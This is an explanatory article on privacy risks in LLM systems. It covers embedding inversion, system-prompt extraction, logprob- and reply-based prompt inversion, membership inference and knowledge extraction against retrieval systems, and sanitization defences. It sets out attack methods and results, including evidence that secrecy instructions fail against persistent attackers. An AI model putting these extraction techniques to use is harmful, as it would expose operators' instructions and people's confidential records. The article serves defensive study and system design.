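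Restricting who can read the stored embeddings doesn't affect search quality, and it matters more as attacks become easier to prepare. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that recovers the main meaning of a text without training a separate attack model for each embedding model. Every reconstruction attack surveyed in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked texts with their embeddings. A hospital that runs a private embedding model can withhold that access, but anyone can buy access to a commercial one.

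Access rules also have to cover deleted records. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave its numbers in storage. *Ghost Vectors* found that an intruder could still use those numbers to reconstruct text. The paper recommends encrypting stored embeddings, regularly replacing the keys and destroying the old ones, so that old copies become unreadable.

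## Can outsiders recover the hidden instructions and documents in a prompt?

A retrieval system copies the text of matching documents into the prompt, so encrypting the database doesn't protect those documents from someone who can get the model to reveal the prompt. The prompt may also contain the operator's instructions, worked examples from real conversations, a customer's record, and sometimes a password or key for another system. OWASP listed prompt leakage among the ten main risks of generative AI applications in 2025, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Prompt leaking* (2026).

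In November 2026, a hacker known as Pliny published what was supposedly the full hidden prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running on Fable 5.2. The text had 953,659 characters, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About 330,000 of those characters described 128 tools. The system prompt that Anthropic itself publishes for the model has 31,881 characters. Anthropic had not confirmed that Pliny's text was genuine. Such a leak mainly exposes the company's methods, because these instructions are normally the same for every user. A leak is more serious for customers when the operator's software has added their records to the prompt.

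An outsider can try to make the model repeat its hidden text, which is called prompt extraction, or try to infer the text from replies to ordinary requests, which is called inversion. Inversion doesn't require the model to quote anything.

### Getting the model to repeat its prompt

Language models are good at copying text they have just processed, including the hidden prompt. Companies train chat models not to repeat it on request. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues tested 20 different requests for hidden text on two versions of Llama 2. The best request recovered 36.5 percent of prompts exactly from the basic version, which had no chat training. None of the 20 recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version, which also had an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

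Newer attacks adapt to the model's refusals. *Just Ask* (2026) tested secrecy instructions on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, using known system prompts so the researchers could compare the recovered text with the original. With no defence, the recovered text's similarity in meaning to the original averaged 0.719. A general instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered this by only 6 percent, and for Claude it raised the score from 0.600 to 0.616. A detailed description of known attacks lowered the average to 0.587. These scores don't show how much of the exact wording leaked, since two prompts on the same subject can be similar in meaning without sharing many details.

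*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a secrecy instruction did more to protect the core content of a prompt. But the attacks it tested weren't designed to get past defences. An instruction may therefore stop a curious customer, but an operator shouldn't rely on it against someone who keeps changing their approach.

### Inferring a prompt from token probabilities

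A model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prompt, including parts that have no visible effect on the reply. Suppose the hospital assistant's prompt contains a hidden note about a patient's last visit. The model might give "gout" a 3.5 percent probability as the next word if the note mentions a broken wrist, and 5 percent if it mentions a swollen toe. The model will usually answer "diabetes" in both cases, but anyone who can see the logprobs can tell the two notes apart.

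A model's next-token probabilities can contain information about words from much earlier in the text. Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and compared the probabilities before and after. When the replaced word was far back, the probabilities of the most likely tokens hardly changed, but those of unlikely tokens still differed slightly.

Language model inversion recovers a prompt from the probabilities a model computes for the next token. Morris and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B more than two million prompts and recorded these probabilities after each one. They then trained a second model, the inverter, to write the prompt from the probabilities alone. On prompts it hadn't seen in training, the inverter recovered 27 percent exactly from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23 percent from the chat version. Direct requests to the chat version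 had recovered none.

An outsider may learn little from the probabilities for one token about parts of the prompt that only matter later in the reply. A hidden instruction to end every answer with an emergency number, for example, has more effect on the last sentence than on the first. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues therefore built PILS, an inverter that uses the probabilities for a series of tokens (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*).

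Complete lists of probabilities for many tokens would be too large and expensive to collect. But all the logits for one token depend on a much shorter hidden vector, so the attacker needs only about as many logprobs per token as that vector has entries. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is around 4,600 instead of 100,277. PILS can therefore use 21 tokens while collecting fewer logprobs than the older method would need for one.

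The following results are for Llama 2 Chat. The best version of PILS was trained on the first 32 tokens of each reply and used 64 tokens in the tests.

| Hidden prompts | Recovered exactly by the best earlier method (%) | Recovered exactly by PILS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, similar to the training data | 23.4 | 51.1 |
| Programming requests | 16.9 | 60.5 |
| Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness | 6.6 | 13.0 |

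PILS did much worse on system prompts. Nazir and colleagues measured recovery by token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that belong in the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that PILS recovered. A perfect copy scores 100. PILS scored 89 on general instructions but only 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. An attacker would then have many of the right words, but usually not the original sentences. Nazir and colleagues think PILS probably did worse on system prompts because chat training discourages models from revealing them.

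Training an inverter for a commercial model would also be expensive. Collecting 4,600 logprobs for each of 16 tokens in two million replies would add up to about 147 billion. An attacker could instead train an inverter on an open model and use it on the commercial one, but PILS transferred poorly. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B scored 38 at recovering general instructions given to Mistral 7B, while a method that used only text scored 61.

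Nazir and colleagues note that a provider can block their attack by removing logit bias, and many of the newest models no longer return logprobs. Outsiders can still try to recover a prompt from the model's replies.

### Inferring a prompt from the replies alone

The text of a reply often reveals the question. If the reply is "Bogotá", the question was probably about the capital of Colombia. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that an attacker looking for a system prompt can send many messages and compare the answers, while one who intercepts another user's reply may have only that reply to work with.

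In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that needs only one reply. They generated text from the target model, reversed the order of the tokens, and trained a new model on the result to predict the previous token instead of the next one. They then trained it on 400 real prompts with their replies. Given another reply, the new model works backwards from the end of the reply into the prompt.

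On prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens, the method had an exact-match score of 65 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17 percent for Llama 2 7B. The 65 percent can't be the share of prompts recovered in full, because each of those would have a token F1 of 100, making the average at least 65, and the average in the same test was 64. The score may count matching tokens instead. Exact recovery was also much worse when Suhail and colleagues applied the same inverter to replies from GPT-4o, though the reconstructed prompts were often close in meaning.

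For system prompts, withholding logprobs may not make much difference. Nazir and colleagues compared PILS with an earlier text-only method that had also trained on a few system prompts. The text-only method scored 48 and 36 on the two collections, and PILS scored 51 and 44. The comparison is rough because the text-only method attacked GPT-3.5 and PILS attacked Llama 2 Chat. Both methods recovered the gist of many prompts, but neither would reliably recover a random password, which has no effect on most replies and can't be guessed from context.

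### What answers reveal about retrieved documents

Retrieved documents are easier to expose, because retrieval is meant to put their contents into answers. Sometimes an attacker already has a document and wants to know whether it is in the operator's collection. If a law firm's assistant can answer detailed questions about a confidential contract, the firm probably has a copy.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, turned this idea into a membership inference attack. A language model writes five questions about different parts of the document. The attacker sends each question with a short summary of the document to help the search find it. Another model then checks whether the document supports any of the claims in each answer. A supported answer adds a point, an "I don't know" subtracts one, and the attacker averages the points. For example, four supported answers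 and one "I don't know" give (4 − 1)/5, or 0.6.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the attack on collections of medical and scientific documents, each with 1,000 documents in the database and 1,000 left out. They also tried four defences. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 means guessing) for a system using the open model Phi-4:

| Defence | Nutrition and medicine | Computer science and other fields | COVID-19 research |
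|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| Random noise in the output | 0.913 | 0.916 | 0.836 |
| Reordering the retrieved documents | 0.975 | 0.986 | 0.904 |
| Protective instruction | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.908 |
| Rewording the question | 0.977 | 0.953 | 0.846 |

Noise helped the most, but the attack remained accurate. When Nguyen and colleagues turned retrieval off in a system using Llama 3.1, the scores fell to about 0.5, so the attack was detecting the documents rather than the model's general knowledge.

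In the best case, the attack identified 91 percent of the documents in the collection and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. If an attacker checked 1,000 contracts and the firm held ten of them, the attack would find about nine but also flag about ten that the firm didn't have. Checking a document cost around 0.02 cents, so the attacker could afford to ask more questions about the 19 flagged contracts.

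The questions were hard to detect because they looked like ordinary research. GPT-4 classified only 6 percent of those aimed at the nutrition and medicine collection as attacks. A specialised detector caught 74 percent, but also flagged 60 percent of harmless questions.

Other attackers don't have the document and want to read it. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six such attacks. Five used text that steered the search towards new documents, along with a request to repeat whatever the search found. A language model that screened incoming questions blocked most of these, but not the sixth attack, which used natural questions with no request for a copy.

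Telling the model to summarise documents instead of quoting them also reduced copying. It cut one attack's word overlap with the retrieved text from 100 to 4 percent on Vietnamese medical questions, but only from 61 to 36 percent on Chinese medical conversations. Making the search ignore weakly related documents stopped nearly all the attacks at the strictest settings, but also missed documents that honest users needed. Qi and colleagues conclude that no single defence gives complete protection.

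Stopping a model from copying a document doesn't necessarily keep the document's facts secret. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removed any 8-gram matching a protected document. Under normal retrieval, the models copied 20-token passages in 64 to 89 percent of cases without a defence, and in none with the filter. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adjusting each to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3 percent of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B.

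### What each defence removes

These defences work at different points. Refusal instructions, copy filters and withheld logprobs leave the secret in the prompt, while the other three measures keep it out:

| Defence | What it removes | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refuse | Some direct disclosures | Anything in the prompt, if the attacker gets past the refusal |
| Filter for copied text | Matching passages in replies | Reworded or translated facts |
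| No logprobs | Precise token probabilities | Anything the text of the replies reveals |
| Access check before retrieval | Documents this user may not read | Documents this user may read |
| Credentials kept outside the prompt | The password or key | Data the model can fetch through the operator's software |
| Leaving out unneeded data | The data itself | Whatever the remaining text implies |

A model can't disclose a document that the database never returns, so it matters when a system checks access. Many systems search the whole collection first and then discard documents the user isn't allowed to read. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which this approach exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 percent of queries. In a separate test they cite, enforcing the rules inside the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2 percent to zero over 1,000 queries. The two tests began with very different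 leak rates, so they don't measure how much better one approach is than the other.

Checking permissions before the search also hides whether forbidden documents exist. Suppose a system normally fetches the three best matches for a question, and two of them are confidential. If it removes those two after the search, the user gets only one document and may guess that others were withheld. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore recommends that a document's embedding should have no influence on the search results of anyone who can't read the document.

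In a shared conversation, the system has to check everyone's permissions. If a doctor and a billing clerk use the hospital's assistant together, a document that only the doctor may read could reach the clerk through the reply. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes retrieving only documents that every participant may read. It also proposes using a fine-tuned model only if every participant may read all the documents used to fine-tune it.

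The access rules also need to be exact. Liu and colleagues describe an AI filter that inferred permissions from users' roles and was right only 85 percent of the time. Access checks also don't prevent copying by people who are allowed only to read a document, such as subscribers to a commercial database. Only 16 of the 118 studies in the survey considered an attacker with legitimate access.

Credentials rarely need to be in the prompt. When the hospital's assistant needs a laboratory result, the model can request it by name, and the operator's software can attach the key and fetch the result. The key should expire within minutes and work only for the current patient, so that a thief who finds it in a log can do little with it. The software must also check whether the user may have the result, because an attacker could obtain another patient's result without seeing the key by prompting the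 model to request it.

### Leaving the secret out

Suppose the prompt is identical whether a patient has diabetes or gout, and the model has no other access to the diagnosis. Then for every possible reply r,

Pr[r | diabetes] = Pr[r | gout]

If the model never receives the diagnosis, its replies contain no information about which diagnosis is correct, even if an attacker sends unlimited queries, reads every logprob and gets past every refusal. In differential privacy terms, ε is zero for that fact. Checking access before retrieval and keeping credentials outside the prompt are reliable because they also keep the secret from the model. Instructions and training only make the model less likely to disclose a secret it already has.

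The guarantee fails if the secret affects the prompt indirectly. For example, if the software adds a warning about sugar to the prompt only for patients with diabetes, the warning reveals the diagnosis. The guarantee also fails if the secret is in the model's training data or in anything its tools can fetch.

For example, an online pharmacy's assistant might answer the question "When will my parcel arrive?" The pharmacy could put the customer's whole file in the prompt, or look up the delivery date and include only that:

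| Customer's file | In the prompt with the whole file | In the prompt with one field |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | yes | yes |
| Home address | yes | no |
| Medicines | yes | no |
| Staff notes about past complaints | yes | no |

Suppose the person typing is the customer's partner, using an unlocked phone, who wants to know what the medicines are for. If the whole file is in the prompt, the pharmacy depends on the model to refuse. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the refusal, and the attempts are independent, the partner has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the prompt contains only the delivery date, the partner cannot extract the list of medicines, however many times they try.

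The smaller prompt makes some conversations slower. If the customer next asks whether the medicine is safe with ibuprofen, the software has to make another lookup, and it might first ask the customer to log in again. The software has to decide whether to allow the lookup, because if the model could fetch any field, the partner could try to get it to fetch the medicines.

Operators can't leave out everything they want to hide, because the model needs some instructions to do its job, but they can move some rules into software. The pharmacy can have software approve or reject each discount the model proposes, instead of telling the model that it may offer unhappy customers up to 20 percent off. No one can then extract the limit from the prompt, although a customer could still find it by asking for larger and larger discounts.

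## How can sensitive data be removed from a prompt, and what can still be inferred?

People who type their own messages can also leave secrets out, to keep them from the model's provider and from anyone who later reads the provider's logs or queries a model trained on those logs. Cryptographic methods can let a model work on text that the provider cannot read, but they are very slow. *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov et al., 2025) reports that the best of them needed more than 16 minutes to run BERT, a small and dated language model, once. The practical alternative is sanitization, which means removing, replacing or blurring the sensitive parts of a prompt before it leaves the user's computer.

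Suppose a doctor sends a chatbot this message:

> Write a letter asking Helena Marsh's insurer to cover febuxostat for her gout. Helena is 47, her patient number is 4481-2093, and she is the only vet in Port Ellery. Ruth Okafor prescribed allopurinol, but it gave Helena a rash.

Febuxostat and allopurinol are both gout drugs. The chatbot can't write a convincing letter unless the prompt mentions the treatment and the rash, so the provider will learn that somebody has gout. Sanitizing the prompt may still keep the provider from learning who that person is.

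### Masking names and numbers

The simplest method replaces each identifier with a label. Microsoft's *Presidio*, an open-source toolkit, finds names and places with a trained model, a technique called named entity recognition. It finds card numbers and similar identifiers with fixed patterns, rules and checksums, which are digits calculated from the other digits. A tool of this kind might turn the doctor's message into:

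> Write a letter asking PERSON's insurer to cover febuxostat for her gout. PERSON is 47, her patient number is 4481-2093, and she is the only vet in PLACE. PERSON prescribed allopurinol, but it gave PERSON a rash.

The patient number is still there because the hospital's format doesn't match any of the tool's patterns. The hospital can add a pattern for it, but someone has to think to do so. Microsoft warns users that Presidio may miss sensitive information and that they need other protections.

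The chatbot also can't tell the patient from the doctor who prescribed the drug, though numbered labels would solve that problem. The letter comes back with labels where the names should be. Masking makes other tasks impossible. For example, the model can't identify which bank accounts hold more than $2,000 if the software has masked the account numbers and balances.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) measured how much answer quality fell when personal details were removed from 237 real messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. An AI judge compared new answers from GPT-4o mini with the original ChatGPT answers. The new answers were at least as good 88.2 percent of the time when GPT-4o mini saw the full message, and 77.2 percent of the time when it saw the message without the personal details.

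### Replacing details and changing them back

Software can use invented details instead of labels, as long as it uses the same ones throughout:

> Write a letter asking Julia Crane's insurer to cover febuxostat for her gout. Julia is 47, her patient number is 7316-5508, and she is the only vet in Wexcombe. Paula Denner prescribed allopurinol, but it gave Julia a rash.

The provider returns a letter about Julia Crane, and the doctor's computer restores the original names and number. *Hide and Seek (HaS)* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this with two language models small enough to run on a personal device. The first replaces names, dates, places and amounts. The second uses both versions of the message to restore the original details in the provider's answer.

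The method worked well for translation. With the larger version of the restoring model, the quality score fell by 2.3 percent when the first model invented replacements and by 0.9 percent when the software used labels. Chen and colleagues also trained a third model to attack the method by guessing the original text. Its guesses had an average similarity to the original of about 0.67 with invented replacements and 0.59 with labels, where 1 means identical. Most of the text was never hidden, so these scores don't show how many names the attacker recovered.

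Replacement fails when the answer depends on facts about the real person or place. If the doctor also asks for the hospital nearest to Port Ellery, the provider will look for one near Wexcombe. Chen and colleagues therefore exclude requests for factual knowledge. Some replacements also have to be consistent with each other. Software that changes Paris to Rome in "Paris is the capital of France" must also change France to Italy.

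Roy Chowdhury and colleagues produce the replacements with format-preserving encryption, which turns an eight-digit patient number into another eight-digit number rather than the string of random characters that ordinary encryption would produce. The computer can reverse the encryption with a secret key, so it doesn't have to store a growing list of real and invented names. With format-preserving encryption, GPT-4 correctly answered all 31 questions about facts in a document, compared with only 71 percent with ordinary encryption.

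In the basic version of this scheme, the same key always turns Helena Marsh into the same invented person, so the provider can see that ten messages concern one patient and combine the clues in them. A new key for each conversation would prevent this, but the doctor's computer would have to keep every key as long as it might need to restore an old reply.

Encryption doesn't suit numbers that the model has to reason about. If it turned Helena's age from 47 into 12, the model might discuss treatment for a child. For ages, salaries and similar values, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues add noise under a variant of differential privacy called metric differential privacy. For any two possible ages x and x′, and any set of possible outputs O, the noisy mechanism M must satisfy

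Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

The further apart two ages are, the easier it may be to tell them apart. The mechanism meets this condition by replacing a true age x with age i with a probability proportional to exp(−ε|x − i|/2). At ε = 1, Helena's reported age is still 47 about 24 percent of the time and is within five years of it about 94 percent of the time. The provider learns that she is middle-aged, but not her exact age.

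The software can't remove this noise afterwards unless it has stored the original value, so the letter may say that Helena is 45, and the doctor has to correct it. Noise can do more harm to calculations. On questions about company accounts, GPT-4o's median error was 40 percent at ε = 0.1 and 2.4 percent at ε = 2, compared with zero on the original figures. Related numbers also need to change together. If a message gives a monthly salary of $1,000 and an annual salary of $12,000, the software should add noise to one and calculate the other from it.

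### Generalizing and rewriting

Generalization replaces a detail with a broader description:

> Write a letter asking a patient's insurer to cover febuxostat for her gout. The patient is in her forties and works with animals. Her doctor prescribed allopurinol, but it gave her a rash.

The letter loses almost nothing, because the insurer's decision doesn't depend on Helena's exact age or job. Other requests lose more. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wanted the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Sanitizing the prompt changed this to the most interesting route from a city in the Balkans to a city in Italy. The provider's stronger model suggested an overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari, and a small model on the user's side then added Belgrade and Rome to the answer. An AI judge gave the result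 full marks for usefulness, although the provider's model had never compared routes from Belgrade.

A trusted local model can also write an entirely new prompt. In PAPILLON, Li and colleagues have it ask the provider's model for the help it needs without passing on the user's message. For Helena's letter, it might send:

> Write a formal letter asking a health insurer to cover febuxostat for a patient who developed a rash on allopurinol. Leave gaps for personal details.

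The local model then combines the reply with the doctor's original message. It has to judge which details matter. If it leaves out the rash, the provider's letter will lack its main argument. Li and colleagues improved the local model's instructions by automatically testing many versions of them. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, they got these results on the same 237 messages:

| Who answered | Answers at least as good as the original (%) | Personal details that reached the provider (%) |
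|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, full message | 88.2 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, personal details removed | 77.2 | 0 |
| Local model alone | 81.5 | 0 |
| Both models, using PAPILLON | 85.5 | 7.5 |

The local model alone did better than GPT-4o mini with a redacted message, so for requests like these, a user with a good local model would have been better off using it than sending out a heavily masked message. PAPILLON gained another four points by exposing a few details. That gain is uncertain because human raters agreed with the judge's quality ratings only 65 to 71 percent of the time. The gain also depends on the local model. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama scored 58.0 percent and let 39.3 percent of the details through.

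Rewriting sometimes changes the request. In one case, the user wanted an email rewritten, but the local model sent the provider a question about cheap transport. Rewriting also works poorly for translation, because the provider needs the text itself. When Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate sentences containing names into German, the quality score was 0.287 for the original text, 0.278 with their method and 0.175 with PAPILLON. They acknowledge that a better set-up might have improved PAPILLON's score.

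### Scrambling every character

The methods so far require software to recognise what is sensitive. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, avoid this by scrambling the whole message. Their method uses local differential privacy, in which the user's own computer adds the noise before anyone else sees the data. Each character can be any of k symbols. The computer keeps it with probability

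e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the other k − 1 symbols at random. Any particular wrong symbol then has a probability of 1/(e^ε + k − 1), so the true character is e^ε times as likely to appear as any given alternative. That is exactly the limit that differential privacy sets for one character.

With the 26 letters of the alphabet and ε = 3, each letter survives with a probability of 20.1/45.1, or about 0.45. An eight-letter name survives intact only 0.16 percent of the time, which is 0.45 multiplied by itself eight times before rounding. The study used 94 printable symbols, so a character survives only 18 percent of the time at ε = 3, and 72 percent at ε = 5.5. At the higher setting, the start of the doctor's message might become:

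> Wr5te a lKtt8r ask9ng HQlenx M2r7h's inEur0r

Most readers can still work out "Write a letter asking" and "insurer". The first name could be Helena or Helene, and the surname could be Marsh or March. The provider's model repairs the text as well as it can, then carries out the request.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues asked two models to repair and summarise 1,304 medical records and 10,000 emails from the Enron collection. The table shows how many words GPT-4o mini restored exactly in the medical records. "Sensitive" words here are those in names, addresses, telephone numbers and other identifiers.

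| ε per character | Ordinary words restored (%) | Sensitive words restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| 5.0 | 42.9 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 70.0 | 17.9 |
| 6.0 | 83.1 | 33.9 |
| 7.0 | 92.5 | 74.1 |

At ε = 5.5, the summaries were about 80 percent similar to summaries of the original records. A second repair attempt raised the share of sensitive words restored from 17.9 percent to only 19.3 percent. Full names were harder to restore than single names, and street addresses were harder than cities and states.

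The researchers had expected common words to be easier to restore because models see them more often in training, but word frequency didn't consistently explain the difference. Context seems to matter more. A scrambled version of "Please call a doctor" is readable because few other words would make sense in those positions. Even when a damaged word is clearly a name, though, the rest of the sentence usually gives no reason to choose Chervy over Cherry or Sherry.

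This also limits what the method protects. A model could probably use the drugs in Helena's message to restore the word "gout". Someone with a list of the hospital's patients could look for the name closest to "HQlenx M2r7h". The formal guarantee does little to prevent this because the privacy losses for separate characters add up. A six-letter name scrambled at ε = 5.5 per character has a total ε of 33, which is far too high for useful protection. The study's results therefore measure how hard it is to guess a name from the prompt alone.

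At comparable levels of protection, scrambling characters preserved the summaries better than an older method that replaces whole words with similar ones. Presidio usually preserved them well too, but offered only one setting. It also protects only the information it detects, and Batan Arachchige and colleagues note that it may miss an internal record number or telephone extension that their method would scramble.

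### Choosing what to hide by context

Other recent methods try to identify which details reveal the most and which ones the answer needs. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) divides a prompt into short spans and gives each a privacy score. The score is high if a detector recognises the span as an identifier, or if hiding the span makes it much harder for a local model to infer something sensitive from the rest of the prompt. "The only vet" could therefore get a high score even though it contains no name or number.

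A second set of scores measures how much spans depend on each other. If hiding "allopurinol" makes it harder for a local model to reconstruct "rash", the two have a strong link, and hiding either one may spoil the answer. PromptGraph looks for the set of spans S with the highest value of

(total privacy score of the spans in S) − λ × (total strength of the links that touch S)

where λ sets the importance of keeping the context. Suppose "Port Ellery" has a privacy score of 0.9 and one link of strength 0.2. With λ = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, hiding it gains 0.9 − 0.04 = 0.86. If "rash" has a privacy score of 0.1 and links with a total strength of 1.7, hiding it gains 0.1 − 0.34 = −0.24. The software would hide the town and keep the rash.

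Gu and colleagues tested this on medical questions, conversations to summarise and programming requests. They ran two attacks on the sanitized prompts and the model's replies. One tried to recover the exact hidden values, and the other tried to infer what type of information was hidden or what it meant. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the provider's model:

| Method | Sensitive content hidden (%) | Exact values recovered (%) | Attributes inferred (%) | Programming score (0 to 1) |
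|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking by fixed patterns | 62.0 | 8.7 | 70.0 | 0.510 |
| Hide and Seek | 73.4 | 28.3 | 70.5 | 0.403 |
| InferDPT (random changes to the text) | 81.2 | 7.8 | 47.2 | 0.263 |
| DP-OPT (differentially private prompt design) | 31.3 | 32.0 | 67.6 | 0.439 |
| ProSan (weighs risk against word importance) | 65.0 | 9.4 | 61.2 | 0.459 |
| ALSA (also considers context and task) | 56.0 | 20.2 | 65.4 | 0.321 |
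| PromptGraph | 87.3 | 4.5 | 34.7 | 0.536 |

PromptGraph did best on all four measures here, although simple masking gave better programming answers with two other models. The comparison doesn't include unprotected prompts, so it doesn't show how much PromptGraph lowers answer quality overall. Details that help an attacker often help the model too, so removing them can lower quality. In a test without the context-based privacy score, attribute inference rose from 34.7 to 55.5 percent, but the programming score also rose, from 0.536 to 0.650.

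Liu and colleagues examined this overlap by removing sensitive statements from 384 prompts, each containing five such statements. A second model scored the answers before and after each change. In requests for a specific task, removing information about users' relationships lowered the average score by 14.25 points, while removing health information raised it by 0.19 points, probably because most of the health information was irrelevant to the task. The scores have no natural unit, but the difference shows why a fixed list of forbidden details works badly.

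The best way to hide a detail also depended on the type of request. For requests to carry out a task, deleting health information scored 14.04 points better than replacing it, as an invented condition can mislead the model. In supportive conversations, replacement scored 1.64 points better, because an invented condition still let the model respond with sympathy. In Helena's case, replacing allopurinol with a random drug could lead the chatbot to write a letter with a false medical argument, while leaving the drug out would only make the letter weaker.

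Details can also make each other redundant. If a message describes someone as a student, deleting a sentence about studying hides very little. Liu and colleagues trained a small local model, Veilmind-4B, to take such connections into account. It can keep, remove or replace each detail, and it has one mode that favours privacy and another that favours useful answers. They compared it with PAPILLON and with PUFT, which rewrites prompts to keep only the details a task needs, on 200 test prompts:

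| Method | Answers at least as good as without protection (%) | Sensitive statements left in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PUFT, fixed list of details | 60.5 | 54.0 |
| PUFT, adapted to context | 48.0 | 42.4 |
| PAPILLON, optimised | 24.0 | 32.3 |
| Veilmind-4B, favouring privacy | 66.0 | 40.5 |
| Veilmind-4B, favouring usefulness | 87.0 | 72.8 |

Veilmind-4B gave much better answers than PAPILLON but left more sensitive statements in the prompt. Even in its more private mode, two out of five remained. The usefulness scores depend heavily on the test. On the 237 messages from Li and colleagues' experiment, PAPILLON scored 24.9 percent in this study, compared with the 85.5 percent Li and colleagues reported. The two teams used different AI judges, which may explain part of the difference.

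### What the remaining text gives away

A message can reveal personal facts that its author never stated. Someone who complains about school fees and a long drive to the coast gives clues to their age, family and location. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues studied how language models make such inferences. Liu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that harmless-looking prompts can be enough to build a detailed profile of the user.

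Gu and colleagues found that masking did little to prevent attribute inference. When prompts were masked using fixed patterns, the attacker recovered only 8.7 percent of the exact values but succeeded at attribute inference 70 percent of the time. Working out just the type of a hidden detail could also count as a success, so the 70 percent figure isn't the share of hidden diagnoses the attacker identified. Still, an attacker who knows that the hidden detail is a diagnosis can easily guess which one if the prompt mentions allopurinol.

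A prompt can still reveal sensitive information after a method has hidden every listed detail. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user described having an avoidant attachment style, a tendency to keep emotional distance, and asked how to develop a secure one. The sanitized prompt was a question about what "someone" could do to have a secure attachment style. The automatic privacy check detected no leakage, but a reader would still suspect that the user doesn't have one.

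Noise has the same weakness when the alternatives have something in common. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) describes software that replaces the name of a medicine with that of a similar one. The provider can't be sure which medicine the patient takes, but may still learn what it treats. If the software replaces allopurinol with another gout drug, the provider can infer Helena's diagnosis as easily as before.

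Inference becomes more harmful when it leads to a name, which is called re-identification. Suppose the provider knows the doctor's region from the account's address, and the region has 3,000 women aged 47, one in 1,000 of whom is a vet. The masked message then describes about three people, and the clue that she is the only vet in her town may settle which one. Generalization helps here because it makes the group larger:

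| What the message says about the patient | Women in the region who fit |
|---|---|
| Aged 47, a vet | about 3 |
| In her forties, a vet | about 30 |
| In her forties, works with animals | about 300 |
| In her forties | about 30,000 |

The last three rows assume that there are ten times as many women in their forties as women aged exactly 47, and that one woman in 100 works with animals. An attacker with other information could narrow each group further. An insurer with a list of patients who take allopurinol would need very few extra clues to identify the patient, and so would a provider that can connect this message with others from the same doctor.

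### The case against sanitization, and the reply

Ganesh and colleagues argue that sanitization gives users "a misplaced sense of safety", citing several attacks in which language models reconstructed or inferred sensitive information from sanitized text. Lists of sensitive words and categories also work poorly when moved from one subject to another, because a detail that is harmless in one setting may identify someone in another. Some tools offer a slider to balance privacy and quality, but Ganesh and colleagues call this control illusory because people interpret the scale differently and the actual risk depends on the message.

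Ganesh and colleagues reviewed 31 research papers on protecting prompts and 11 publicly available tools. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed methods meant for every use of a language model, and more than half didn't discuss how their methods might fail. All 11 tools were for general chatbot use. Ganesh and colleagues think no single method can suit everyone. They consider sanitization acceptable for someone who wants help with casual emails, but not for an employee summarizing confidential company documents or a runner who wants to keep a fitness plan from advertisers.

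Their most serious criticism is that an imperfect tool can be worse than none, because users who trust it may share information they would otherwise have withheld. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens. Masking leaves a doctor better off if they would have sent the full message anyway, but they may be worse off if they would otherwise have written the letter without a chatbot.

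The strongest argument for removing direct identifiers is that they cause the most immediate harm. As Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out, a thief can use a card number or social security number without reading the rest of the message. A simple program can find every such number in millions of stolen messages, whereas inferring who wrote each message takes more work and produces mistakes. Removing Helena's patient number keeps it out of the provider's logs and any model trained on them.

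Imperfect detection still provides this benefit. In one translation test, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' software found 97 percent of the names, ages and amounts. If a stolen log held three million such details, detection at that rate would leave 90,000 exposed. Users as a group would be much better protected, but the software would not help those whose details it missed.

Long documents are harder to protect because one missed name can expose the person throughout. In a test with story summaries, the same researchers' software hid 92 percent of the characters' names, and the average summary had about eight characters. If the software misses each name independently, about half of such summaries will still contain at least one real name. A company that sends long case files to a provider therefore needs to check the sanitized text first. Thoughtworks (2026), a consultancy, also cautions that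 Presidio isn't foolproof, after its teams used it with language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules.

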